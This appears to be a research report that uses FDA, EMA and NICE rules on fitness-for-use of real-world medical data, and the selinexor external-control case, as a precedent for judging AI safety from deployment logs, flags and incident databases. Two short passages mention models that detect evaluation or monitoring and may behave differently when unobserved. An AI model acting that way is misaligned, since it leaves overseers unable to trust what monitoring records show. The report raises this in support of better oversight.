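# Fit-for-use assessment of real-world medical data as a precedent for judging AI safety from deployment data

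## Real-world data and AI deployment records

Medical regulators use "real-world data" to mean data about patients' health or care that hospitals, insurers and registries routinely collect outside research studies. Real-world evidence is a conclusion about a product's use, benefits or risks based on an analysis of such data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, distinguishes the two terms because a sound conclusion needs both good data and good analysis. Its current device guidance, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), repeats both definitions.

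AI products produce similar records. Deployment data, also called telemetry, are the logs, automatic flags, user ratings, complaints and incident reports collected while people use a chatbot or ride in a driverless car. Most of these records exist for reasons that have little to do with measuring safety, but companies and their critics still draw safety conclusions from them. Drug regulators have already had to work out when they can use data collected for other purposes. They require the data to be fit for use, which means relevant and reliable enough for one stated question and decision, so the same database can be fit for one question but not for another.

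### What randomisation buys

To learn whether a drug works, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same patients without it. Nobody can observe that, so a trial uses a second group of patients for comparison. In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets the drug, so the choice doesn't depend on patients' age, how ill they are, or anything their doctors haven't recorded. With enough patients, the two groups end up with roughly the same mix, and if one group then does clearly better, the treatment is the likely reason. Burcu, Dreyer and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world evidence to support regulatory decision-making for medicines*, point out that randomisation should balance unmeasured risk factors as well as measured ones. Statistical adjustment cannot replace this balance in unmeasured factors.

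When everyone in a trial gets the drug, researchers can compare them with an external control, which is a group from another trial or from real-world data that did not get it. The obvious danger is confounding, in which analysts mistake the effect of some other difference between the groups for an effect of the drug.

Suppose a drug has no effect. Nine in ten patients with a mild form of the disease survive the year, and five in ten with a severe form. The trial's doctors enrol mostly mild cases because they want patients who can travel to appointments, while the hospital records used as the external control contain mostly severe cases.

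| Group of 100 | Mild cases | Severe cases | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial patients, on the drug | 80, of whom 72 survive | 20, of whom 10 survive | 82 |
| Hospital records, no drug | 40, of whom 36 survive | 60, of whom 30 survive | 66 |

A drug with no effect appears to save 16 lives in every hundred. If the hospital recorded severity, an analyst can compare mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe, and the apparent benefit disappears. If the hospital didn't record it, the data contain no sign of the error. If the researchers had instead pooled the same 200 people and assigned each to a group by coin toss, both groups would have had about 60 mild and 40 severe cases, and about 74 survivors each.

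When a trial's controls come from outside records, it loses blinding as well as protection against confounding. In most randomised trials, neither patient nor doctor knows who is taking the drug, which keeps hope and expectation from affecting the measurements. Changes in diagnosis over time can also bias the comparison. FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) gives the example of inherited disorders that doctors once recognised by their symptoms and now catch earlier with genetic tests. Patients in a new trial will seem to live longer after diagnosis than patients in old records, even on a drug with no effect, because they were diagnosed at an earlier stage of the disease. The guidance, which FDA still listed as a draft in March 2026, says analysts can reduce such biases but cannot eliminate them.

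A regulator might settle for an external control when there are too few patients to split into two groups, or when the disease is deadly, no good treatment exists, and doctors cannot in conscience assign half the patients to go without. Burcu and colleagues add a practical reason, that patients who see the control arm as the worse option refuse to enrol, drop out, or switch to the new drug midway. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Master Protocols Using External Controls*, an earlier FDA draft on rare diseases confined external controls to life-threatening diseases with unmet need, a highly predictable natural course, and an expected drug effect large enough to be self-evident. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, for instance, so a drug that shrinks many of them hardly needs a matched comparison group. If the effect is modest, however, a bias of ordinary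 size could account for all of it.

A trial that follows a few thousand selected patients for a year or two will probably miss an injury that takes a decade to appear, or one that affects one patient in fifty thousand. Routine records cover more people for longer, so they may be the best available source for detecting such harms.

### The 2016 Act and the 2018 framework

The US Congress formalised this practice in the 21st Century Cures Act, signed on 13 December 2016. Section 3022 required FDA to set up a programme for evaluating real-world evidence to help support new uses for drugs already on the market and to help meet FDA's requirements for post-approval studies. The mandate did not cover the first approval of a new drug.

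The Act originally defined real-world evidence as data from "sources other than randomized clinical trials" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2016). In 2017 Congress changed "randomized" to "traditional". The change matters because a trial can assign patients at random and still use routine data. *Framework for FDA's Real-World Evidence Program* (FDA, 2018) describes ADAPTABLE, a trial that set out to assign 20,000 heart patients at random to one of two aspirin doses and to identify deaths, heart attacks and strokes from ordinary health records and insurance claims. An AI company uses much the same design when it assigns users at random to two versions of a model and compares the logs.

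Under the 2018 framework, FDA considers whether the data are fit for use, whether the study design can provide adequate scientific evidence on the regulatory question, and whether the investigators ran the study to FDA's standards. According to the framework, FDA had long used routinely collected data to watch for harms after approval, and by August 2018 its Sentinel System could query records on more than 100 million people. But FDA had accepted such data as evidence that a drug works only in limited instances, mostly in cancer and rare diseases.

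That history is an imperfect precedent for AI, because Sentinel looks for harms in drugs that have normally been through trials already. Most AI products reach the public without any randomised trial of their effects on people, so judgments of their safety have to rely on deployment data more than judgments of drug safety usually do.

The European Medicines Agency is still working out when an external control is acceptable. After a workshop in November 2025, it published a concept paper, *Development of a reflection paper on the use of external controls*, but it has not yet published the reflection paper. AI law is further behind. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice require providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to collect and analyse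 data after release, but do not specify how to analyse it. California's incident-reporting law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a few frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control.

### Who makes the records, and why

Deployment data matter because tests before release cannot settle whether an AI system is safe. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for this in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. Testers work in controlled settings that leave out most of what real users do, and the same input can produce different outputs. Some models can also detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside one, a problem that does not arise with drugs. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats monitoring after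 release as a complement to testing, comparable to routine quality control on a hospital scanner, and warns that monitoring may be limited when organisations hold their data separately.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to combine three kinds of information: where companies have integrated models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and impacts follow. They argue that only the combined information can causally link use to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division and finds that practices for collecting application data are inconsistent and rarely standardised. In practice, an analyst gets one kind of information at a time, each from someone with their own purpose.

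**Usage logs** are the fullest deployment records. The company running the product stores requests and responses automatically, partly to fix faults and bill customers. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) lists other uses, including safety monitoring, usage analysis, further training and the detection of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Logs can also supply the total amount of use, which analysts need as the denominator when calculating event rates. But logs usually don't show what the user did after closing the window. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's application may not even see the conversation.

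**Automatic flags** come from software, often another AI model, that scans the logs for conversations likely to break the company's rules. The company builds this software to enforce those rules and sets it to produce a number of alerts its staff can handle. The software's sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Unless both are known, a count of flags is an unknown mixture of real cases and false alarms.

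**User ratings**, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, come from a minority of users, and companies collect them mainly to improve the product. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examined doctors' feedback on software that drafts their clinical notes and found that much of it was unrelated to safety. A doctor who spots a dangerous error may also correct it without reporting it, so a hospital can infer very little from a lack of feedback.

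Outsiders compile **incident databases**. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another. Both gather news reports, so they over-represent sudden, dramatic events that the English-language press covered.

California requires every company testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which is based on news coverage, to check how well the news tracks the official count. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most 4 autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the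 two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Some of the gap is expected, because minor collisions rarely make the news. Still, using the news-based series to judge whether collisions were rising would have been little better than guessing.

### Four kinds of safety conclusion

People use these records to support claims of very different strength:

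1. A harm exists.
2. A harm occurs at a given rate.
3. One system is safer than another.
4. A severe harm is absent, or rarer than a stated bound.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm exists. The case need not be typical, and nobody has to know how many people use the product. But it does need provenance, a documented path from the first recording to the final analysis, so that others can check that it happened. If the harm is in the output itself, such as a chatbot recommending a poisonous dose, an authentic log is enough evidence. If a person was harmed afterwards, someone still has to argue that the product contributed, and a single case has no comparison group to support that argument.

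A rate needs a reasonably complete count of harms and a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both stress that a raw count of reports mixes three things:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

If ten million conversations produce one harm in every 100,000, and one harm in ten reaches a database, the database will hold ten reports. If there are thirty the next year, use may have tripled, the product may have become three times as dangerous, or press attention may have led people to report more harms. The count alone isn't enough to determine which. The number of genuine harms on record is still a minimum for the true number. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for harm or use spans more than a factor of a hundred, which seems right but is probably harder to do than it sounds.

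To show that one AI system is safer than another, an analyst needs a harm rate for each, measured the same way in groups that are alike in whatever else affects the harm. Otherwise the comparison is confounded, as it would be if the 82 and 66 survivors were instead trouble-free users of two chatbots, one popular with accountants and the other with teenagers in distress. If the same unknown share of harms goes unreported for both systems, it cancels out of the ratio of their rates, and an analyst can compare them without knowing either true rate. The assumption that the share is the same is usually the weak point. FDA also advises against using external controls to show non-inferiority, meaning that a product is not appreciably worse than its rival. A developer who says that a new model is no less safe than the last one is making this kind of claim. One reason for caution is that careless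 measurement tends to make differences look smaller, which can make a non-inferiority study succeed even when the product is worse.

Showing that a harm did not occur is harder still, because the data must be able to reveal the harm if it had occurred. Abraham and colleagues label the stage before any recorded incident "No Evidenced Occurrence", and warn against reading it as proof that no harm took place. It is easier to put an upper bound on the harm's rate. If a harm occurs in each conversation independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a million randomly drawn conversations without the harm give 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 3 in a million.

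That assumes a perfect detector. If the detector catches only one true case in five, the bound rises to 15 in a million, which would allow up to 15,000 cases a week in a product handling a billion conversations a week. If nobody has thought to look for the harm, the sensitivity may be zero, and then logs without a detected case give no bound, however many there are.

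## How the FDA judges relevance and reliability

The FDA set out its tests most fully in its medical device guidance of 18 December 2025, which replaced a version from 2017. The guidance is for companies that want to use health records, insurance claims, registries or data from the devices themselves to support an application or in safety studies after approval. It makes recommendations and leaves the legal standard of evidence unchanged. It doesn't cover adverse event reports, the nearest medical equivalent of AI incident databases.

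Each company assesses its own data and submits the assessment for FDA to check. A commitment letter for 2023 to 2027, tied to the fees that device makers pay FDA, called for more clarity about "fit-for-purpose" data. The guidance describes such data in terms of relevance and reliability, which FDA thinks better reflects its intent. These terms also separate the problem of records that lack something the study needs from the problem of inaccurate records, since data can have either problem without the other.

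### Relevance

Relevant data show who received the product, what happened to them, and what else might explain the result. The FDA calls this data availability. For a device, the best proof of what a patient received is the device identifier, a code that identifies the maker and the exact version or model. If a hospital records only "hip implant", an analyst may attribute one model's failures to another.

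Few data sources contain everything a study needs, and FDA sometimes accepts ways of filling or working around the gaps. The guidance gives examples, most of which FDA adapted from real applications. In one, a company had run a trial in which every patient received its device, so it needed a comparison group. It found one in a US registry that recorded device identifiers. The registry lacked an important background factor, which the participating hospitals added from their own health records. It also lacked the outcome that trials of such devices normally use, so the company and FDA agreed on a substitute that both the registry and the trial had recorded. FDA accepted the comparison as the main basis for approving a new use of the device.

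Records must also cover each patient for long enough, and everywhere the patient gets care. Patients may travel to a specialist hospital for a procedure but go to the nearest emergency department when something goes wrong. The specialist hospital's records will then show the procedure and no complication. FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), the final drug guidance on health records and insurance claims, explains that a record exists only if the patient has contact with the health system. When a patient disappears from the records, an analyst often can't tell whether the patient recovered, got worse or went elsewhere.

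Qiu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations for the Integration of Clinical Trials and Real-World Data*, a consensus paper with co-authors from FDA, warn against keeping only patients who have a full year of records. Such a rule selects people who stayed alive and observable for the year, which distorts the outcome under study. They advise choosing patients only on information available at the index date, the day from which an analyst starts counting each person's follow-up. FDA wants the index date to fall at a similar point in the disease for both groups.

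If one data source isn't enough, a company can link it to another. The linkage may require an exact match on an identifier or accept a probable match on partial information, such as the first letters of a name. Bad linkage can count one person twice or leave events out of a patient's history, so FDA wants the matching rules fixed beforehand. In another of the device examples, a company matched its own patient database to claims from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to study an implant's safety in patients with a new condition. These patients had more adverse events than the implant's existing users. FDA had expected this, and a separate literature review had found similar rates, so the result didn't prevent approval.

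Timeliness means that the data reflect current practice. Doctors change how they diagnose a disease or stage a cancer, and a new strain of a virus may become dominant. Data from before a major change may not help answer current questions.

The last relevance factor is generalisability, whether the people studied resemble those who will use the product. Qiu and colleagues show why it matters with an example based on DEVOTE, a trial that compared two insulins. Suppose that one insulin lowers the risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by 1 percentage point in patients who already have cardiovascular disease and by 3 points in those who don't. In the trial, 63 per cent had the disease, so the average benefit is

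0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 3 = 1.74 points.

If only 40 per cent of the wider population has it, the average benefit there is

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.20 points.

Both figures are correct, but for different populations. An analyst can convert one into the other only if the data show who has cardiovascular disease and if no unrecorded factor also changes the size of the benefit.

### Reliability

The FDA uses "accrual" to mean how data get into a source. A company should explain why the data were collected, how staff or machines captured each item, how long entry took, and what processing followed, including any changes made to protect privacy. It should also give the version of the source and the date of extraction. Insurers, for example, adjust and correct claims for some time after submission, so the same query can give different answers in March and June.

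Each item then needs a conceptual definition, such as "heart attack", and an operational definition, which is the rule that finds heart attacks in the data. The rule might require one diagnosis code, or two. The FDA warns that a small change in this rule can greatly change the result. For important items, it may be appropriate to decide what sensitivity and specificity would be acceptable, then check the rule against a better source, for instance by comparing insurance claims with doctors' records.

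Completeness is hard to judge because data can be missing for different reasons. The 2024 drug guidance distinguishes data that a source should contain but doesn't from data that nobody meant to collect. A missing blood test result could mean that the doctor never ordered the test, the patient skipped it, the laboratory never sent the result, or the result was lost when the database was later converted. The reason affects how the gap biases an analysis. If doctors order the test mainly for patients who look ill, the patients without a result are healthier than the rest, and an analysis that drops them will make the disease look worse than it is.

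FDA therefore asks companies to measure missing values for each item, set thresholds for unacceptable levels in advance, and estimate how much bias the gaps could cause. It gives no standard threshold. Setting one early matters because a company that has already seen a favourable result will find it easy to decide that 30 per cent missing is tolerable. In the registry comparison, some data were missing, but the company repeated the analysis under other assumptions and showed that the conclusion didn't change.

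Data collection should be consistent across sites and over time. If a hospital changes its diagnostic criteria during the study, the company should document the change and estimate its effect. It should also keep an audit trail from the "first instance" (the data as the company first received them) to the final analysis. A company that buys a processed dataset should get as much of the earlier history as it can from the seller, although failing to obtain participant-level data doesn't by itself rule out a study.

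The device guidance also puts sample size under reliability. Large databases can shrink quickly because analysts often match patients on a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with their recorded characteristics would be in the treated group. If 100 people in a database of 1,000 received the device, matching each of them to one other patient discards 800 of the remaining 900, or 89 per cent. The drug guidance puts the number of patients under relevance instead, which suggests that the choice of heading matters little.

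### Fit for which decision

The FDA provides no scoring tool and doesn't endorse one type of data source over another. Nobody can judge a database fit for use in general, because most of the factors depend on the study question. For example, outpatient records that omit hospital stays may be excellent for studying repeat prescriptions but are generally unsuitable for studying a side effect that puts people in hospital.

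Whether data are fit for use depends on the decision they will inform as well as the question being asked. Suppose a harm affects 2 per cent of the 10,000 people who use one product and 1 per cent of the 10,000 who use another. The rule used to identify the harm has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
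| True cases found | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 98 | 99 |
| Cases counted | 258 | 179 |

Product A is twice as dangerous, but the count makes it look only 1.44 times as dangerous. That is good enough for a regulator deciding whether to investigate product A. It is a poor basis for a label telling doctors how much greater the risk is, and a worse one for claiming that the two products are about equally safe. In the 2024 guidance, FDA likewise says that some misclassification may be tolerable when looking for early signs of a problem or when the expected effect is large, but that a study measuring a drug's effect should minimise it.

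How much a conclusion relies on the data also depends on the other evidence. The linked claims in the Medicare example only supplemented a literature review, but the comparison in the registry example was the main evidence, so each factor mattered more.

### Why the protocol comes first

A researcher who already has the outcome data can try several databases, definitions and time periods and report only the combination that looks best. If a product has no effect and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent analyses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Analyses of the same patients overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a reader who sees only the reported analysis cannot correct for the others.

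FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Real-World Data and Real-World Evidence* (2023), the final guidance on observational drug studies, says FDA must be confident that nobody chose the data source or the analysis to favour a conclusion. Companies should list every source they evaluated, explain why they used or rejected each one, and keep a log of who had access to the data and which analyses they ran. They may check beforehand whether a database has enough patients and the right variables, provided they don't compare outcomes between the treatment groups.

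The device guidance adds that the people writing the protocol should not have access to the outcome results, and companies should date and justify every later change. In the registry example, FDA reviewed the propensity scores before the company analysed any outcomes. If the two groups had been badly matched, the company could have learned that without knowing whether the mismatch helped its product.

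The order matters even more for external controls. In its 2023 draft guidance on externally controlled trials, FDA tells companies to choose the control group before the trial starts rather than after a single-arm trial has finished, when they already know what survival figure they have to beat.

### European and British frameworks, and the changes of 2026

The drug and device guidances apply much the same tests. The 2024 drug guidance defines reliability as accuracy, completeness and traceability, and gives more detail than the device guidance on problems with health records and claims data. The 2023 draft on external controls focuses on whether the treated group and the external control group are comparable, and leaves the quality of data sources to other guidance.

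The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its own version, the real-world data chapter of its *Data Quality Framework for EU medicines regulation* (2026), on 16 March 2026 and published it on 27 March, after a consultation that closed in February 2025. The consultancy Exponent (2026) says the chapter emphasizes fitness for use and transparency, and that EMA recommends it as a companion reference for companies preparing applications.

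In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund. The NICE (2022) framework sets no minimum standards for acceptable evidence. According to NICE's *Assessing data suitability*, data should have good provenance and be fit for purpose "in relation to the research question", and whether a source is acceptable may depend on how it is used. NICE also wants researchers to publish their protocols, including the analysis plan. The three agencies have different jobs, but each judges data in relation to the question being asked, and none relies on a fixed threshold.

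In March 2026, the FDA adopted M14, an international guideline on observational drug safety studies that use real-world data, and, according to RegASK's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Non-Interventional Studies Using Real-World Data* (2026), withdrew its own 2013 guidance. In June, it issued revised draft guidance that makes one good trial plus confirmatory evidence the default for showing that a drug works, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains. Companies will probably submit more real-world data as a result, because it could supply some of that confirmatory evidence.

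The research company IQVIA (2026) lists no revision of the device factors among the policy changes from January to June. It does list NEST Mark, a draft tool from the device-data organisation NESTcc for evaluating data sources in a standard way. A mark of this kind could certify how carefully a registry collects and checks its data, so that applicants wouldn't each have to repeat that work. Applicants would still have to check that the registry contains the outcome their own study needs.

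### The factors applied to AI records

One of the device examples resembles AI deployment data. FDA had ordered the manufacturer of a software device to study its safety in use. The software automatically uploaded data on how patients used it, which established their exposure. These data did not show whether patients had been harmed, so the manufacturer also emailed participants a monthly survey about adverse events. It then linked the answers to the usage data to see whether the events were related to the device. FDA accepted the usage data as relevant and reliable enough for this purpose.

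The table below adapts the factors to chatbots and similar products. The adaptation is original to this report, and the FDA has not endorsed any of it. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything.

| FDA factor | Equivalent in AI deployment data | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (device identifier) | Model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards active in each conversation | The configuration can change within a conversation |
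| Outcomes | Harm to the user or to someone else | The log usually contains only the text that came before the harm |
| Covariates | The user's age, purpose, expertise and state of mind | Companies often don't know these, and collecting them intrudes on privacy |
| Follow-up and continuity of care | Linked accounts and products over time | People switch between rival companies' products, and no insurer sees all of their use |
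| Linkage | Logs joined to complaints, surveys or medical records | The sources rarely share an identifier |
| Timeliness (change in clinical practice) | A model update, a new safeguard or a new jailbreak | The product may change before the study ends |
| Generalisability | The users, languages and tasks that the safety claim covers | A general-purpose model has no single intended use |
| Accrual | Written rules for what the company logs, samples and flags | Much of the coding is done by another AI model, which also changes |
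| Completeness and missingness thresholds | The share of conversations deleted, never stored or never scanned | Users may be likeliest to delete the conversations that matter most |
| Consistency across sites and time | The same detection accuracy across apps, countries, languages and months | A detector tested in English may miss harms in other languages |
| Version control and audit trail | A fixed copy of the logs, the detector and the analysis code | Privacy rules may require the company to delete the original |
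| Protocol before outcomes | An analysis plan completed before anyone sees the flags | Safety staff have to watch the flags every day |

Exposure should be easier to establish for AI than for drugs, because software can record its own version automatically, while a pharmacy claim shows only that a patient collected the pills, not that they took them. But long follow-up conflicts with timeliness when the product keeps changing. An implant stays the same in the patient's body for ten years. If a company updates its chatbot every two months and a harm such as emotional dependence takes six months to develop, an affected user has talked to at least three versions. A study of one version would miss the slow harm, and an analyst who combines versions can't tell which one caused it.

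Generalisability is also hard to establish for chatbots. The FDA can compare a study's patients with a device's intended population. But a chatbot's users include programmers, children and people in crisis, and an average rate across all users may not be accurate for any of these groups. The practical solution is to limit the claim, for example to adults who ask about medicines in English, and then check whether the logs can identify those conversations.

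The difficulty in the last row can be reduced with existing technology. A company can't ask its safety staff to ignore this week's flags, but it can write the protocol before releasing an update, apply that protocol only to conversations after the release, and record which analyses it ran.

The FDA's list of factors doesn't cover products that behave differently when they detect monitoring. Rao and colleagues list detecting such behaviour as a barrier to security monitoring. For such a system, an intact audit trail shows that nobody altered the records, but not that the recorded behaviour is typical.

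### What NIST found about monitoring standards

Rao and colleagues' report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the closest thing to a survey of how people monitor deployed AI. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025. Of the first two, one had 33 staff from federal agencies and the other had 26 outside experts, while the third had 157 attendees. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the comments and passages into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society.

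This method can show what practitioners think is missing, but not how many companies monitor well. NIST didn't record the workshop sessions, so the quotations from them come from notes. The literature review stopped at June 2025.

Still, the complaints are consistent. Rao and colleagues found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others didn't know what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, or what to do after a tool found an anomaly. Each incident database uses its own criteria.

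Several of the gaps correspond to FDA's reliability factors. Participants wanted performance baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review, much as FDA wants thresholds for missing data. They lacked high-quality "ground truth", meaning cases with known correct answers, which is needed to calculate a detector's sensitivity and specificity. Logs were scattered across systems. Employers didn't always know which AI tools their staff used on personal accounts, which resembles the continuity-of-care problem, where a patient's records miss care received elsewhere. Participants also thought organisations learned too little from the telemetry they already had.

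Rao and colleagues list the variety of use cases as a barrier to monitoring, because common tools are hard to build when metrics differ between applications. Medicine has the same difficulty, and FDA responded by standardising the documentation while still judging case by case whether the data are fit for a particular decision. An appendix to the device guidance lists 35 items, from the linkage method to the handling of audit findings, and specifies for each whether the company should submit the information or keep it ready for inspection. An AI standard could also begin with documentation, before anyone agrees on an acceptable level of safety. If two chatbot companies published harm rates with this documentation, readers could at least check whether one rate was lower only because its detector missed more cases.

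## Selinexor: a comparison group that did not match

In August 2018 the drug company Karyopharm asked FDA to approve selinexor, a pill for multiple myeloma, which is a bone marrow cancer that doctors can treat but not cure. The main evidence came from STORM, a trial in which every patient took selinexor with dexamethasone, a steroid already common in myeloma treatment. The main analysis covered 122 patients who had all taken five standard myeloma drugs. Their disease was refractory to at least one drug in each of three classes, meaning it had barely responded or had worsened during treatment or soon afterwards.

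STORM had no control group, so it couldn't show whether selinexor made its patients live longer. Karyopharm looked for similar patients in a database that the company Flatiron Health compiles from the records of US cancer clinics. It found 64 who had not taken selinexor and compared their survival with that of the trial patients. FDA's reviewers examined this comparison in detail in the *NDA/BLA Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation* (2019) and concluded that it was not adequate even to put STORM's survival figures in context.

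### The original result

Median survival was 3.7 months for patients in the records and 9.5 months for patients in the trial. The hazard ratio was 0.41, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.65.

A hazard is the rate at which people who are still alive die at a given time, and a hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. If 10 of every 100 record patients alive at the start of a month die during it, a ratio of 0.41 means that about 4 of every 100 trial patients do. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The usual method assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. It can include patients who were still alive when the study ended, even though their full survival times are not yet known.

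Chance alone would rarely produce a ratio as low as 0.41, but the confidence interval accounts only for chance. It would be just as narrow if the trial patients had lived longer for reasons unrelated to selinexor.

### Who was in each group

FDA learned of the study when it received the finished report. Karyopharm had not submitted a protocol or an analysis plan beforehand, so FDA could not be certain that the company had fixed its methods before seeing the results. FDA did not publish its framework for real-world evidence until December 2018, after the application, but it had issued guidance on safety studies using electronic health data in 2013. Karyopharm replied that it would discuss protocols in advance in future. It also said it had meant the analysis only to show agreement with published results, although the study reported a hazard ratio and a p-value, which go beyond that purpose.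 Six months later, *Improved Overall Survival (OS) with Oral Selinexor Plus Low Dose Dexamethasone (Sd)* (Richardson, Jagannath and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides co-written by several Karyopharm employees, used a revised version of the comparison to suggest a survival benefit.

The entry rules also favoured the trial patients. STORM's doctors could not enrol anyone they expected to live less than four months. Karyopharm applied no such rule to the record patients, whose median survival was under four months. Doctors often misjudge how long a patient will live, but STORM's would presumably have turned some of these patients away. Trial patients also needed adequate liver, kidney and bone marrow function, and Karyopharm set no equivalent requirements for the record patients. It also excluded record patients who had taken any of the five standard drugs in a clinical trial, although people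 fit enough for one trial were probably the best match for those in another.

Of the 64 record patients, 28 received no further myeloma treatment (27, according to another passage of the same review), some probably because they had become too ill. Every STORM patient was well enough to start a new drug, so the comparison partly measured the difference between people who could continue treatment and people who couldn't.

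Doctors rate a cancer patient's general fitness with a performance score, in which 0 means fully active and higher numbers mean more disability. The score was missing for 20 of the 64 record patients, or 31 per cent, and Karyopharm grouped them with the patients who scored 0. The effect was large:

| | Record patients | Trial patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0, among those with a recorded score | 4 of 44 (9%) | 37 of 119 (31%) |
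| Score of 0 or missing, among all patients | 24 of 64 (38%) | 40 of 122 (33%) |

By their recorded scores, the record patients were much less fit than the trial patients, but the grouping made them appear slightly fitter. Any statistical adjustment using the grouped scores would have treated 20 people of unknown fitness as if they were in the best condition.

Karyopharm tried to make the groups more alike by weighting patients with propensity scores. But it left time since diagnosis and whether patients had received a stem cell transplant out of the scores, and the weighted groups still differed on both.

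### When the clock started

Survival runs from the index date to death, so moving the index date changes the result even if patients live no longer. Karyopharm set the index date for trial patients at the failure of their last treatment before selinexor, and for record patients at the end of the treatment that completed the set of five drugs. At that point, a record patient's disease might not yet have become refractory to all three classes. According to FDA, many record patients may not have lived long enough to reach the stage of treatment at which patients entered STORM.

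The trial patients' index date caused a further problem, immortal time bias. Patients who died between the failure of their last treatment and the first dose of selinexor never joined STORM, so the trial group contains no deaths during that interval. The interval still counted towards the survival time of everyone who joined.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Eleven patients' treatment fails on the same day, and they live for between 1 and 14 months afterwards. Another eleven have the same survival times but apply to join a trial of a useless drug. Enrolment takes three months, and four of them die while waiting.

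| | Records | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Months from treatment failure to death | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 12, 14 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 12, 14 |
| Median from treatment failure | 5 | 7 |
| Median from month three, among people still alive then | 4 | 4 |

The useless drug appears to add two months of life. The difference disappears if the analyst instead measures everyone's survival from month three and leaves out the four patients from the records who died before then.

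In the real data, no trial patient died or left follow-up until about 1.2 months after the index date. By then, about 22 per cent of the record patients had died or left follow-up. FDA's reviewers treated this as the minimum immortal time bias. They couldn't tell how long the interval lasted for the average trial patient.

Another of Karyopharm's survival figures has a similar weakness. Tarius SAC Tracker's *Background Analysis* (2019) reports that patients whose myeloma responded at least minimally to selinexor had a median survival of 15.6 months, compared with 1.7 months for those whose disease progressed or whose response could not be evaluated. But patients have to live long enough to have a response, and those who die in the first weeks go into the second group whether or not the drug was working. Some gap would therefore exist even if responding to selinexor had no effect on survival.

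### Correcting the comparison

FDA asked Karyopharm to begin follow-up for both groups on the day a patient started their first treatment after taking all five drugs and becoming refractory to all three classes. For trial patients, that treatment had to be selinexor, which excluded the 58 of 122 who had received other treatments in between. The rule also excluded record patients who had received no further treatment, leaving 37 in that group.

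The groups still didn't match. Under STORM's entry rules, all 64 remaining trial patients had a haemoglobin level above 8 grams per decilitre, had at least 50,000 platelets per cubic millimetre, and had already taken an alkylating agent, an older type of chemotherapy. Among the 37 record patients, 70 per cent met the haemoglobin requirement, 84 per cent met the platelet requirement, and 57 per cent had taken an alkylating agent.

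Karyopharm responded with analyses that each corrected for one factor. Richardson and colleagues presented nine of these in 2019, starting from 36 record patients. The hazard ratios ranged from 0.44 to 0.62, and six of the nine confidence intervals included 1. The most revealing analysis left out record patients with low haemoglobin, which raised the record group's median survival from 5.8 to 10.1 months, close to the trial patients' 10.4 months.

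Correcting for one factor does not fix the other mismatches, so FDA applied the haemoglobin, platelet and alkylating agent requirements together. Only 13 patients in the records met all three.

| Comparison | Record patients | Trial patients | Median survival, records | Median survival, trial | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 64 | 122 | 3.7 months | 9.5 months | 0.41 (0.26–0.65) |
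| Same index date, all treated | 37 | 64 | 5.2 months | 10.4 months | 0.49 (0.26–0.91) |
| Also matched on three entry rules | 13 | 64 | 12.6 months | 10.4 months | 0.63 (0.25–1.58) |

Flatiron's network covered about 2 million patients with all kinds of cancer. Only 126 of the myeloma patients that Karyopharm identified had taken all five drugs, and about a tenth of those remained after FDA's corrections. Each added rule made the comparison fairer but left fewer patients, and the final group still didn't meet all of STORM's entry rules.

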